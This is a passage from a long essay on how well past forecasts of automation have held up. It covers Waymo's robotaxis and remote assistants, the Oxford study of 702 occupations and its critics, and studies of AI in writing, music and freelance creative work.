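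The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68 per cent below the human rate, though its president added "on a limited scale". The study covered 50 million Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, according to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Austin was the exception, as the title suggests. Streetsblog (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent for Phoenix, 71 per cent for Los Angeles and only 35 per cent for San Francisco, where differences in what counts as reportable may have affected the result. The study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Deaths are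 harder to compare because the American rate is just over one per hundred million miles, and even Waymo's total distance is too short to give a reliable figure.

These numbers apply only to the places and conditions Waymo has chosen. Its cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), so they still depend on maps, as they did in 2013. In 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and returned to them at the end of July. A person with a licence can drive in a town they have never seen, which is partly why driving looked so hard to automate.

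The service has also needed investors willing to wait for a profit. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately, but the division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. In the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of its miles in California carried no passenger. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether a driverless taxi is cheaper to run than one with a driver, and until it is cheaper, people may keep much of the work for economic reasons alone.

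Driverless cars took a long time to get this far. Susskind dates the first one to 2005, two years after the economists' paper, although he notes that such early cars had only a low level of autonomy. Waymo has run a robotaxi service in a few cities since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that at that pace it would probably reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 the company reported just over 400,000. Someone in 2003 could have correctly predicted both that people would still do nearly all the driving in twenty years and that machines could learn to do it.

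### From the driver's seat to the remote desk

In 2013, each Google self-driving car carried a human driver to deal with emergencies. Such safety drivers did not always stay alert. Waymo has since removed them from its passenger service and relies on remote assistants, who respond when a car sends a request for help. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. Some vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, so the number on the road per assistant is lower. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 11,800 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The count excludes the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

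The role of these assistants is disputed. Waymo says they do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a specific question, an assistant offers advice, and the driving system decides whether to use it. A specialist team in the United States handles harder matters, such as coordinating with emergency services after a collision.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about the remote assistants who help their self-driving cars. His office agreed in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that these assistants generally do not steer or brake, although Tesla's can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Its main complaint was that all seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Without that figure, it argued, nobody outside the companies can judge how autonomous the cars are.

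They also objected that half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Signals take about 250 milliseconds to reach the overseas assistants, compared with 150 for those in the United States. The staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research had set a limit for giving advice, which is what Waymo's assistants do.

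Their most serious evidence concerns Waymo's assurance that the car can reject bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected the advice but did not. The case shows that an assistant's mistake can lead the car to make one too, but a single case gives no failure rate. The senator's staff could only ask whether distance or the assistant's licence contributed.

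Data from California have since filled part of the gap. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped its cars there during 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides or one every 200 miles or so. The count may miss questions that assistants answered while a car kept moving. At that rate the cars do nearly all their own driving, but they still stopped for help about 1,750 times a day in one state. The rate per mile was no lower than in the previous quarter. If that rate stays level, Waymo will need more assistants as its fleet grows.

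### Truck drivers

The driving job in the 2003 table was truck driving, and the prediction about it has held. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million heavy-truck drivers in 2003 and about 2 million in 2024. Driverless freight started much later than driverless taxis. Aurora, one of the companies Markey wrote to, began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, and within weeks put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. The economists were right about truck drivers for at least two decades, but trucking firms had almost no driverless trucks to buy in that period, so the employment figures are little help in predicting how many drivers firms will employ once such trucks are widely available.

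## The Oxford study of 702 occupations

The 2003 theory sorted tasks into four broad groups. Ten years later, Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment* (2013). They gave each of 702 American occupations a probability that machines could take over the whole job. Truck drivers got 79 per cent and telemarketers 99 per cent. The paper's best-known result was that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

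### The three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne started from the 2003 theory but thought computers could already do more tasks than it described, because software could now learn from data. They argued that machines could do almost any task, routine or not, if engineers gathered enough data. The exceptions were tasks that ran into one of three engineering problems, which they called bottlenecks. They thought machines were unlikely, within "the next decade or two", to take over jobs that depended on these tasks.

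The first bottleneck was perception and manipulation. A robot in a cluttered home has to recognise irregular objects, handle them, and notice when it has dropped one. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the surroundings. Kiva Systems, a robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could always determine their location.

Frey and Osborne considered creative intelligence a bottleneck because computers had difficulty telling good ideas from bad ones, and nobody could state creative values clearly enough to program them. They thought computers could produce something new without much trouble, since a program called AARON had already made thousands of line drawings. They wrote that a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of measuring subtlety to make a subtle joke.

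Social intelligence covered negotiation, persuasion and care. Software in 2013 struggled to recognise emotions in real time and respond sensibly to them. Even in text-only contests, chatbots failed to convince judges that they were human, largely because they lacked common sense.

### From 70 labels to 702 scores

To measure how much each occupation depended on these abilities, Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates occupations on standard scales. They chose nine:

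- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces, for perception and manipulation
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts, for creative intelligence
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others, for social intelligence

On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

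The scales measure what a job demands of a person, not whether a machine could do it. Frey and Osborne made that judgment themselves, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. They picked 70 occupations they felt confident about, read the task descriptions, and labelled each occupation 1 or 0. A 1 meant that the best equipment of the day could do every task in the job, given enough data. Cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers, fashion designers and waiters got a 0.

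They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from examples. It combines an occupation's nine ratings into a single number, *f*, and converts that number into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives 50 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent, and −2 gives 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne estimated *f* from the ratings using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar occupations similar values without assuming that each rating has a fixed, separate effect.

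They tested the classifier by training it on half the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It averaged 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This showed that the labels followed a consistent pattern across the nine scales, but not that they were right, because the test compared them only with one another.

The classifier's result could also contradict a label. It gave waiters, whom the researchers had labelled not automatable, a 94 per cent probability of automation, and surveyors, whom they had labelled automatable, only 38 per cent. Frey and Osborne treated their labels as fallible and regarded such corrections as a strength of the method, but this means the 47 per cent figure includes the country's waiters despite the researchers' own label.

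### What the 47 per cent meant

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was 70 per cent or more, and low-risk if it was below 30 per cent. They found that 47 per cent of jobs in 2010 were in high-risk occupations, 19 per cent in medium-risk ones and 33 per cent in low-risk ones. The 47 per cent figure was an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might become able to do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It did not account for wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance or new jobs. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Elsewhere they were less careful, and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline in which machines would replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon".

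The share of jobs rated at high risk depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that a 50 per cent cut-off would have put 64 per cent of jobs at high risk, while a 90 per cent cut-off would have put only 31 per cent in that group.

Other researchers got much lower figures. IFOW's *Automation and the future of work* cites 9 per cent from a team at the University of Mannheim and 14 per cent from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's figure for the United States alone was 10 per cent, according to Axios' *A respite from the robots (but a retraining emergency)* (2018). The Mannheim team estimated the risk for individual workers from the tasks they reported doing, reasoning that two people with the same job title may do different work. Coelli and Borland doubted that this explained the gap. They attributed most of it to the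 team's data, which sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, blurring the differences between occupations.

Frey and Osborne later objected to counting tasks at all. They pointed out that electric lighting ended the lamplighter's job even though nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Anyone assessing the job task by task would have concluded that it was safe.

### The bottleneck that dropped out

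Coelli and Borland found a more basic problem with the 2013 results, which gave jobs needing more dexterity a higher risk of automation. If dexterity holds back automation, their risk should be lower. Manual dexterity averaged 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. The 70 hand labels showed no clear relation to dexterity, so the classifier could not learn from them that dexterity was an obstacle. The study gave roofers a 90 per cent risk of automation and carpenters 72 per cent.

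Coelli and Borland suspected that the machine-learning researchers knew too little about the jobs they were labelling. The researchers labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, but the official task list for those jobs includes interviewing staff and advising managers. The researchers were also told to assume that data would be available, which left out a large part of many jobs, since workers are often employed to collect that data.

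This flaw matters because physical work in unpredictable places, such as car repair, has turned out to be among the hardest to automate. Frey and Osborne correctly identified that obstacle in their text but largely left it out of their scores. One consequence was a score of 74 per cent for personal care aides, who help people with daily life at home. According to Coelli and Borland, the number of these aides grew from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

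### The safe list and the risk list

The occupations that Frey and Osborne ranked as safe included art directors and architects (2 per cent each), software application developers (4 per cent), reporters (11 per cent) and most kinds of scientist (10 per cent or less). The high-risk group included fashion models (98 per cent) and taxi drivers (89 per cent), as well as telemarketers and truck drivers.

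Machines have since made some of their largest gains in the occupations on the safe list. Language models draft news stories and write software, image generators produce the sketches an art director might commission, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Much of this came from developers finding ways around the creative bottleneck. They trained models on a vast amount of human writing and then on people's ratings of the models' answers, so the models learned what people value without anyone having to define it. Frey and Osborne had said a joke-telling computer would need two things close to these, but they misjudged how soon engineers could supply them.

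The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1 million software developers in 2013 and about 1.65 million in 2024. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) gives employment changes for other occupations between 2019 and 2024.

| Occupation | 2013 risk score | Change in US jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Models | 98% | +131% |
| Forklift and similar drivers | 93% | +28% |
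| Roofers | 90% | +5% |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 7–11% | −6% |
| Editors | 6% | −1% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | +4% |

Telemarketers are the clearest success for the forecast. The number of working models, by contrast, more than doubled. Frey and Osborne later presented their forecast for models as an early glimpse of generative AI, because companies did begin to generate images of people who don't exist, but none of the nine scales has anything to do with generating images. The forecast was right that software developers would keep their jobs but wrong that machines would be unable to do much of the work.

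### Did the scores predict job losses?

Coelli and Borland ran the most careful test. They compared the scores with changes in employment from 2013 to 2018 in 701 of the occupations, giving more weight to larger ones. On average, an occupation with a score of zero grew by 13 per cent and one with a score of 100 per cent grew by about 6 per cent. Occupations with higher scores therefore tended to grow more slowly, as expected, but the scores explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations.

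They then asked whether the scores added anything to the theory of 2003. Once they accounted for its four groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7, too small to distinguish from chance. The 2003 groups did better, with routine office and sales work growing by about 1 per cent and the other three groups by 11 or 12. The two approaches largely overlap, since 81 per cent of routine office and sales jobs were also high-risk on the Oxford scores. The test also covered only five years of a forecast meant for ten or twenty.

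Studies of longer periods found similar results. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of such alarms, found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and weaker job growth from 2013 to 2021, which means risk accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated at 99 per cent risk, grew by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest of all 702 occupations, fell by 8.9 per cent. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* reports that in the countries it covered, employment grew over about a decade by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones.

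Broady and colleagues found an average fall of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations, a fall of 6 per cent in medium-risk ones and a rise of 8 per cent in low-risk ones. These averages count every occupation equally, however small, so a few unusual cases can change them. Without the occupation of modelling, the high-risk group would also have fallen by about 6 per cent. The study covered only 70 occupations, and the pandemic occurred in the middle of its period.

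These results count against using the scores as a timeline. If the highest-scoring occupations were the first to be automated, the numbers of underwriters and forklift drivers should not have been growing a decade later. The results cannot settle the study's main claim, which was that machines could do the work.

### Persuasion

Persuasion was one of the scales on which a high score helped place an occupation in the low-risk group. Low-risk occupations averaged 48 on it and high-risk occupations 32. Telemarketers still got the highest risk score. Frey and Osborne's explanation was that some sales jobs involve talking to people but don't require much social intelligence.

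*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with people chosen for their skill at persuasion. The AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the stronger evidence, because O*NET defines persuasion as getting others "to change their minds or behavior", and people may say they agree without acting on it. Within 13 years, therefore, persuasion had failed as a limit on what machines can do, well inside the two decades that Frey and Osborne had allowed.

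The result has less bearing on some of the jobs that the study rated harder to automate because they scored high on persuasion. A canvasser usually asks a stranger for money once, but a sales manager may be dealing with a client of ten years who wants to know whom to call if the product fails. If such clients insist on a person, their preference protects the job.

### The second forecast, in 2023

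Ten years after the original study and less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what machines could do. They conceded that AI could now handle many social tasks online and could recombine existing ideas. But they expected all three bottlenecks to keep limiting automation for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs". They gave no new percentage. Frey told Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that the bottlenecks would not last indefinitely.

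The condition about breakthroughs makes the forecast hard to score, because anyone can call any later advance a breakthrough. The paper's more specific claims are easier to check.

In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne (2023) argued that language models might already be close to the limit of their abilities. Models had already used much of the internet's text, and AI-written text was likely to pollute the rest. Many engineers expected the steady improvement of computer chips to slow around 2025. Training GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had cost about $100 million, much of it for energy. Frey and Osborne also expected models trained on average writing to produce average work.

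This forecast failed. Developers spent far more than $100 million, and they found a way to train models without relying on more human text, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. "Average" also poorly describes the work of a system that beats debate champions. Frey and Osborne had partly anticipated the new training method. They observed that AI does best where the goal is clear, and that false statements are easier to prevent where software can check the truth, but they didn't expect models to improve so much under those conditions.

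The 2023 forecast was also worse than the original on driving. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave taxi driving an 89 per cent probability of automation. In 2023 they expected AI to stay mostly in structured places such as warehouses, because people would not accept fatal mistakes on the road. Contrary to that forecast, Waymo's driverless taxi service has grown since then.

They also changed their minds about travel agents. In 2013 they put the risk to the occupation at 10 per cent, but they later expected it to "vanish", along with telemarketers and call-centre operators. Telemarketing jobs have halved, which fits the prediction, though the figures start in 2019 and include losses from before ChatGPT. The number of customer service representatives had fallen by only 7 per cent by 2024.

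Frey and Osborne also predicted that generative AI would affect the pay of writers and designers by exposing them to more competition. They compared it to satellite navigation, which let drivers without a detailed knowledge of a city compete with those who had it. When Uber entered a city, existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent. The evidence for the prediction is mixed so far. In Broady and colleagues' figures, the average pay of writers and authors rose by 16 per cent between 2019 and 2024, but consumer prices rose by roughly 23 per cent, so their real pay fell. Over the same period, the average pay of reporters and news analysts rose by 70 per cent.

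The prediction that has held up best is that work done in person, and within long relationships, would stay human. Frey and Osborne noted that Amazon gave large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI to negotiate smaller contracts. They expected this to last because companies would not trust an important customer to a system that invents facts, and because people build trust face to face. The first reason weakens as models become more accurate. The second may still hold, but it depends on what customers want, and few studies have yet offered them a real choice between a familiar person and a better machine.

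### When desk work moved to the top

In the 2013 study, Frey and Osborne also found that the risk of automation fell steeply as pay and education rose. They concluded that for low-skilled workers to keep up, "they will have to acquire creative and social skills". Later studies found the opposite pattern. In 2023, the research institute RAND measured exposure using patents and found that cognitive occupations held by educated workers had become more exposed to AI and manual ones less so, with the most exposed occupations towards the top of the pay scale.

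*Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) scored occupations using records of what people did with a chatbot. According to Broady and colleagues, it matched 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024 to the work activities listed in O*NET. An occupation scored highly if people used Copilot for a large share of its activities and usually succeeded. Interpreters scored 0.49 and writers 0.45, near the top of the range. Roofers scored 0.01, and dredge operators, rated at 92 per cent risk in 2013, scored zero.

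Part of the reversal comes from measuring a different technology. The 2013 study covered robots as well as software, while the Copilot scores are based only on conversations with a chatbot. A low score for roofers therefore does not rule out their replacement by better robots.

High scores need the same caution. They are based on what people already use a chatbot for, which is firmer evidence than a panel's guess about the future. But historians scored 0.48, and someone who asks Copilot about the French Revolution is not doing a historian's job. The scores also don't show whether a tool helps a translator finish sooner or makes the translator unnecessary. That depends on how much more translation customers buy when it gets cheaper, and whether they still want a person to check it.

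Up to 2024, higher exposure was not associated with job losses. Broady and colleagues found that employment in 38 of the most exposed occupations grew by 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while employment in 35 of the least exposed fell by 1 per cent. In the final year, however, employment in the most exposed group fell from 8.66 million to 8.62 million, its first decline since 2020.

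## Creative work

The belief that machines cannot create is much older than the Oxford study's claim that creativity is a bottleneck. In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She thought it could do a great deal of mathematics, but wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

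Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but pointed out that, with enough speed and storage, it could imitate any other digital computer, including one that learned. Some critics put the objection differently and said a machine could never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they had been taught. Others said a machine could never surprise us. He answered that machines often surprised him, because people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it.

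Turing suggested getting around Lovelace's objection by building a simple "child" machine and educating it. Developers now make language models in roughly this way, with examples and rewards. Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This describes the Engine better than it describes a language model, because nobody knows how to write out orders for composing a good ghost story. Part of her objection still stands, since people supply the examples.

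"Machines cannot be creative" can mean that they cannot make work people value, that they cannot make anything new to the field, or that they cannot mean anything by what they make. Lovelace was writing about newness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing also answered, was concerned with meaning when he said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Forecasts about creative jobs depend mainly on whether people value the work, since a client may pay for an advertisement that is neither original nor sincere.

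### A program that wrote mazurkas

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a program able to write music like Chopin's or Bach's would have to make its own way through the world and feel what happened to it. He called the idea that a cheap "music box" might soon produce such pieces "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit", a remark he later quoted in *Sounds Like Bach*. UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?* (1996) reports that in the early 1980s he speculated that a program would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep music or become world chess champion. Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

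Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell were instead too optimistic about computers. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Sullivan (1997) recalled the forecast in *Music* when a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, finally came close to fulfilling it. David Cope, a composer at Santa Cruz, had started EMI in the early 1980s when he was stuck on an opera he had agreed to write.

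Cope chose pieces by one composer with similar tempos, ranges and instruments. EMI searched them for signatures, the patterns that make a composer recognisable, then cut the music into fragments and reassembled them. To keep the result coherent, each voice had to flow from fragment to fragment much as it did in the originals, and each fragment had to sit at a similar point in the new piece as in its original.

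In 1995 Hofstadter played through a mazurka that EMI had composed in the style of Chopin, whose mazurkas he knew very well. He writes in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he was "truly shaken". He might not have believed it was a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. When he lectured on EMI, about a third of a typical audience failed to pick out the real Bach from the imitation. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook the EMI mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for EMI's.

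These were informal votes on a handful of short pieces, and Cope's choice of source music partly explained the results. Still, they broke the link Hofstadter had made between having lived and felt and composing moving music, because a program that had done neither had moved a listener determined not to be fooled. Hofstadter worried that Chopin, or music, or the human mind might be shallower than he had thought, but he still believed that something was missing. In a later lecture, *Musical Pattern Versus Musical Meaning*, he traced musical meaning largely to the emotions of the person who first conceived the notes. No listening test can refute that view, but the view no longer predicts what a program can compose.

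### The creative economy as a refuge

By the 2010s the claim had become economic advice. In *Creativity vs. Robots*, a report for the British innovation charity Nesta, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) extended the Oxford study to creative jobs, meaning any that require "the use of imagination or original ideas to create something". They trained a classifier on 120 occupations, 59 that matched a British government list of creative work and 61 that they judged not creative, and used it to score all 702. It rated 21 per cent of American jobs as highly creative, and 86 per cent of the workers in those jobs were at low or no risk of automation by the 2013 scores. The British figure was 87 per cent.

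The method partly guaranteed this result. The 2013 risk scores were based partly on originality and knowledge of the fine arts, and the creativity scores came from the same database. A job that required a lot of originality was therefore likely to be rated both creative and safe, regardless of what machines could do.

Bakhshi and his co-authors warned that jobs considered creative today might not be tomorrow, but the warning was mostly overlooked. Bakhshi told Fortune (2015) that artists, musicians, programmers and architects had "a very high degree of resistance to automation". Nesta cited the 87 per cent figure when it urged the British government to help create a million creative jobs by 2030.

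Consultants at McKinsey counted activities instead of jobs and got a much smaller number. Only 4 per cent of Americans' work activities required creativity at the level of an ordinary person, according to *Half of What You Do at Work Could Be Automated, McKinsey Says* (2015). Even if creativity could never be automated, it would have protected only a small part of the work Americans do.

### Blind tests of writing

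The most demanding test so far, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), compared three language models with 28 writers who had Master of Fine Arts degrees from leading American programmes. Writers and models had the same task of writing an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers then saw unlabelled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 516 college-educated people and the 28 writers, who served as experts but never judged their own work.

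At first the models had only instructions and a few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI. The figures for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios the researchers report.

| Readers and question | AI with prompting only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
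|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | about 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | about 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | about 57% | 70% |

Among experts, the model lost heavily before fine-tuning but afterwards won clearly on style and more narrowly on quality. The fine-tuned model won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result didn't depend on a few easy ones. Clichés explained part of the experts' original dislike of the model's writing, but this effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

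For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed the expert writers after a contest of the same design. When the writers learned that they had preferred the machine's prose, they went through what the researchers call an identity crisis, and some lost confidence in their own judgment of good writing.

The general readers barely agreed with one another, so their results need some care. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, while the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) found a similar divide in 1,471 stories rated by 101 people. Most non-experts favoured readable, richly worded text, while most experts looked for a developed theme and varied rhetoric. This helps to explain why earlier tests of AI fiction contradicted each other. AI could come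 out ahead in a test that recruited ordinary readers and far behind in one that recruited critics.

The test has two larger limits. The prompt specified the content in detail, so neither side had to decide what was worth writing about. The excerpts were also only 450 words long. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue written around 1980, a sceptic asks whether anyone can imagine a computer writing a Proust novel, and excerpts that short can't settle the question. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could not yet sustain plot and theme over thousands of words, though they thought it was only a matter of time. They also noted that people were already assembling whole books from shorter AI passages.

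### Does AI only recombine?

An imitation of Han Kang, however good, is not new to literature. In 2023, Frey and Osborne made this distinction between imitation and novelty their main defence of the creativity bottleneck. They argued that combining Mozart with Schubert would never produce Arvo Pärt, and that no dataset of impressionist paintings would lead to *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917. They asked what prompt Duchamp could have given. They also described a user who asked ChatGPT to explain, in the style of the King James Bible, how to get a peanut-butter sandwich out of a video recorder. ChatGPT wrote splendid prose but advised using a knife.

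Cope had already answered the objection that machines only recombine existing work, and his answer resembles Turing's. He told UC Santa Cruz that composers rarely invent sounds and mostly recombine ones they have heard. If he is right, recombining does not distinguish machines from people. The word "recombine" also covers very different methods. EMI rearranged fragments of scores, whereas a language model generates text a piece at a time from patterns in its training text, and the excerpts from fine-tuned models did not copy sentences from the authors they imitated.

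The objection that machines only recombine existing work can be tested only if someone specifies what a recombining machine could not do. One test would be to train a model only on work made before a certain date and see whether it produces anything like the styles that came later. Another would be to see whether other artists take up something a machine did first, as Go players did with AlphaGo's move 37. In either test, the machine should be compared with people in general, very few of whom ever start a movement.

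Blind preference tests are little help in judging artistic novelty. The organisers of the 1917 exhibition refused to show *Fountain*, and readers choosing between two excerpts would probably have voted against much of what later became important. AI has an easier path to novelty in mathematics because even a strange proof can be checked, whereas people may not agree on the value of a new work of art for decades. Frey and Osborne raised this difficulty when they asked what a developer would optimise for if the goal is something entirely new.

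In a study published in January 2026, a team at the University of Montreal compared several language models with about 100,000 people at naming ten words as different in meaning as possible. The best models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants scored higher on average than every model. The task scores only how much the words differ in meaning, so it is a limited test of the ability to come up with good ideas.

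Earlier experiments tested AI on producing useful ideas. In 2023, Karan Girotra and colleagues had GPT-4 and university students propose cheap products for students, then asked potential customers what they would buy. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas, though people rated its ideas as slightly less novel on average. Frey and Osborne cite a crowdsourcing contest in which the AI's solutions similarly had high potential financial value but were generally less novel than people's.

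AI may also narrow the range of what people produce. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories, some of them with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the assisted stories were about a tenth more similar to one another than the unassisted ones, so each writer had a reason to take the help even though it made the collection less varied. Fine-tuning a model on one author's work would remove the familiar chatbot voice but replace it with another existing voice.

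### Commissions and pay

Freelance websites give the clearest evidence of AI's effect on paid creative work, because they record every job and because ChatGPT arrived suddenly, in November 2022. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers whose work ChatGPT could do, such as copywriters and proofreaders, with freelancers in less affected fields. Within months, the copywriters, proofreaders and others in the first group had lost about 2 per cent of their monthly jobs and 5 per cent of their monthly earnings relative to the second. Designers and illustrators had similar losses after image generators were released, and freelancers with strong records of past work were no less affected than others.

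Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that on another large platform, postings for writing and programming jobs that AI could easily do fell by 21 per cent relative to jobs needing manual skills, and postings for image work fell by 17 per cent. These studies assume that the two kinds of work would otherwise have followed the same trend, and they cover only the first months of tools that are now much better. Freelance work is also the easiest to cut, since a client can stop posting small jobs without dismissing anyone. This may be why American employment of writers still grew between 2019 and 2024.

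Translation has a longer record of automation. In 2025 Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 American labour markets and found that translator jobs grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster. They estimated that without Google Translate, the United States would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The total number of translators did not collapse, so the total alone would not have revealed this effect.

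Musicians' losses are harder to measure. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks were uploaded each day, roughly a third of all uploads, but that they drew only about 0.5 per cent of streams. Much of that listening was fraudulent. These figures do not include background music for videos and shops, where nobody chooses the artist.

AI's low cost will put more pressure on all of these workers. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated that fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3 per cent of what the trained writers in their study would charge for a manuscript of that length. That figure excludes the human work of turning raw output into a book. If readers accept the resulting books, that work may be the part of the job that writers are still paid to do.

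### Labels, law and live audiences

People rate creative writing lower when they are told that AI produced it. In 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans showed people the same pieces with and without this label. The label lowered ratings by about 6 per cent on average, and the researchers found little that removed the effect.

In a 2024 experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT imitate ten famous poets, including Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath. When 1,634 participants tried to tell the imitations from the real poems, they were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated the poems. They preferred the AI poems on most qualities, but those who believed a poem was AI-generated gave it lower marks. The participants were not poetry experts, and many seem to have mistaken the difficulty of the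 real poems for AI incoherence.

This is a rather weak preference limit. A 6 per cent penalty on a rating scale will not persuade many buyers to commission a person when AI costs almost nothing, and the preference may be weaker when people spend their own money than it is in an experiment. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song reached the top of Billboard's country download chart in the United States, although that took only a few thousand sales. The preference also affects purchases only if buyers know what they are buying. The AI detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used caught 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

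Copyright law gives firms a different reason to involve a person. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author, ruling against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not by itself give someone enough control to count as the author, though a person can own what they add, select or arrange. A publisher that releases purely machine-made work in the United States therefore cannot stop others from copying it.

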